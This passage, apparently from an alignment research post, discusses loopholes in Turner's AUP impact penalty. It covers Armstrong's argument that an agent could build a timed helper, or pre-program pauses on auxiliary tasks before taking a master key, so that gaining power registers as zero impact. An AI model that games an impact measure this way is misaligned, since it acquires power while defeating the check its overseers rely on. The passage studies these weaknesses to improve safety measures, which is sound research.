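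Turner's later variant of AUP penalizes the agent only for getting better at its own main goal. A helper that kept this measure down would have to hold back the goal it was built for, so the agent would have no reason to build it. Armstrong replied that the agent could avoid the penalty by timing when the helper starts work, a loophole another reader had noticed first. Suppose the helper takes N steps to build. If the agent finishes on schedule, the helper delays everything for one step and then begins delivering parcels. If the agent finishes one step late, the helper begins at once. At each step, continuing and pausing lead to deliveries that start at the same time, so the attainable value is the same and the penalty is zero.

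The trick works only if some other action, such as making a delivery itself, is slightly better for the agent than waiting. If waiting is already the best choice, Turner's formula makes the agent do nothing. Turner thought his revisions had closed many loopholes and that the weak point was now how the penalty measures inaction. This objection had survived every revision, which he took as some, but not strong, evidence that it was harder than the others.

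### Agents that restrict their own future actions

Armstrong concluded that the helper was one case of a wider problem. The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own later actions.

Taking the master key has an impact of 0.225 when gains count. Before taking it, the delivery robot can program itself to pause before arranging flowers, selling the vase or sweeping whenever it holds the key. If the pauses are the right length, the values for those three jobs stay at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, and taking the key has no measured impact. The pauses don't interfere with the robot's own task, which involves none of those jobs, and it can still use the key for anything else.

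A commenter pointed out that an agent might keep its penalty low by gaining only the narrow ability its task needs. A robot that could use the key only for deliveries would be safer than one that could go anywhere. The measure cannot be used to tell that robot from the one that merely avoids the four auxiliary goals. Turner described the main open problem in the field as keeping the measure tied to the agent's actual power.

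It is also uncertain whether a real agent could build a suitable helper. Armstrong proved that a helper with no penalty can exist under his assumptions, but not that an agent could always build it without incurring a penalty along the way. He thought this step was the most open to criticism, and relied on nobody having proved it impossible. One reader suggested that it might fail if the agent could easily build a specialized machine for each auxiliary goal. Using its parts on one powerful general helper would then lower the value it could attain for all those goals, and the penalty would be high.

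A grid world with loose parts would allow a first test. If the reasoning in the delivery example is correct, an agent will switch from the careful route to building a helper as the penalty weight rises.
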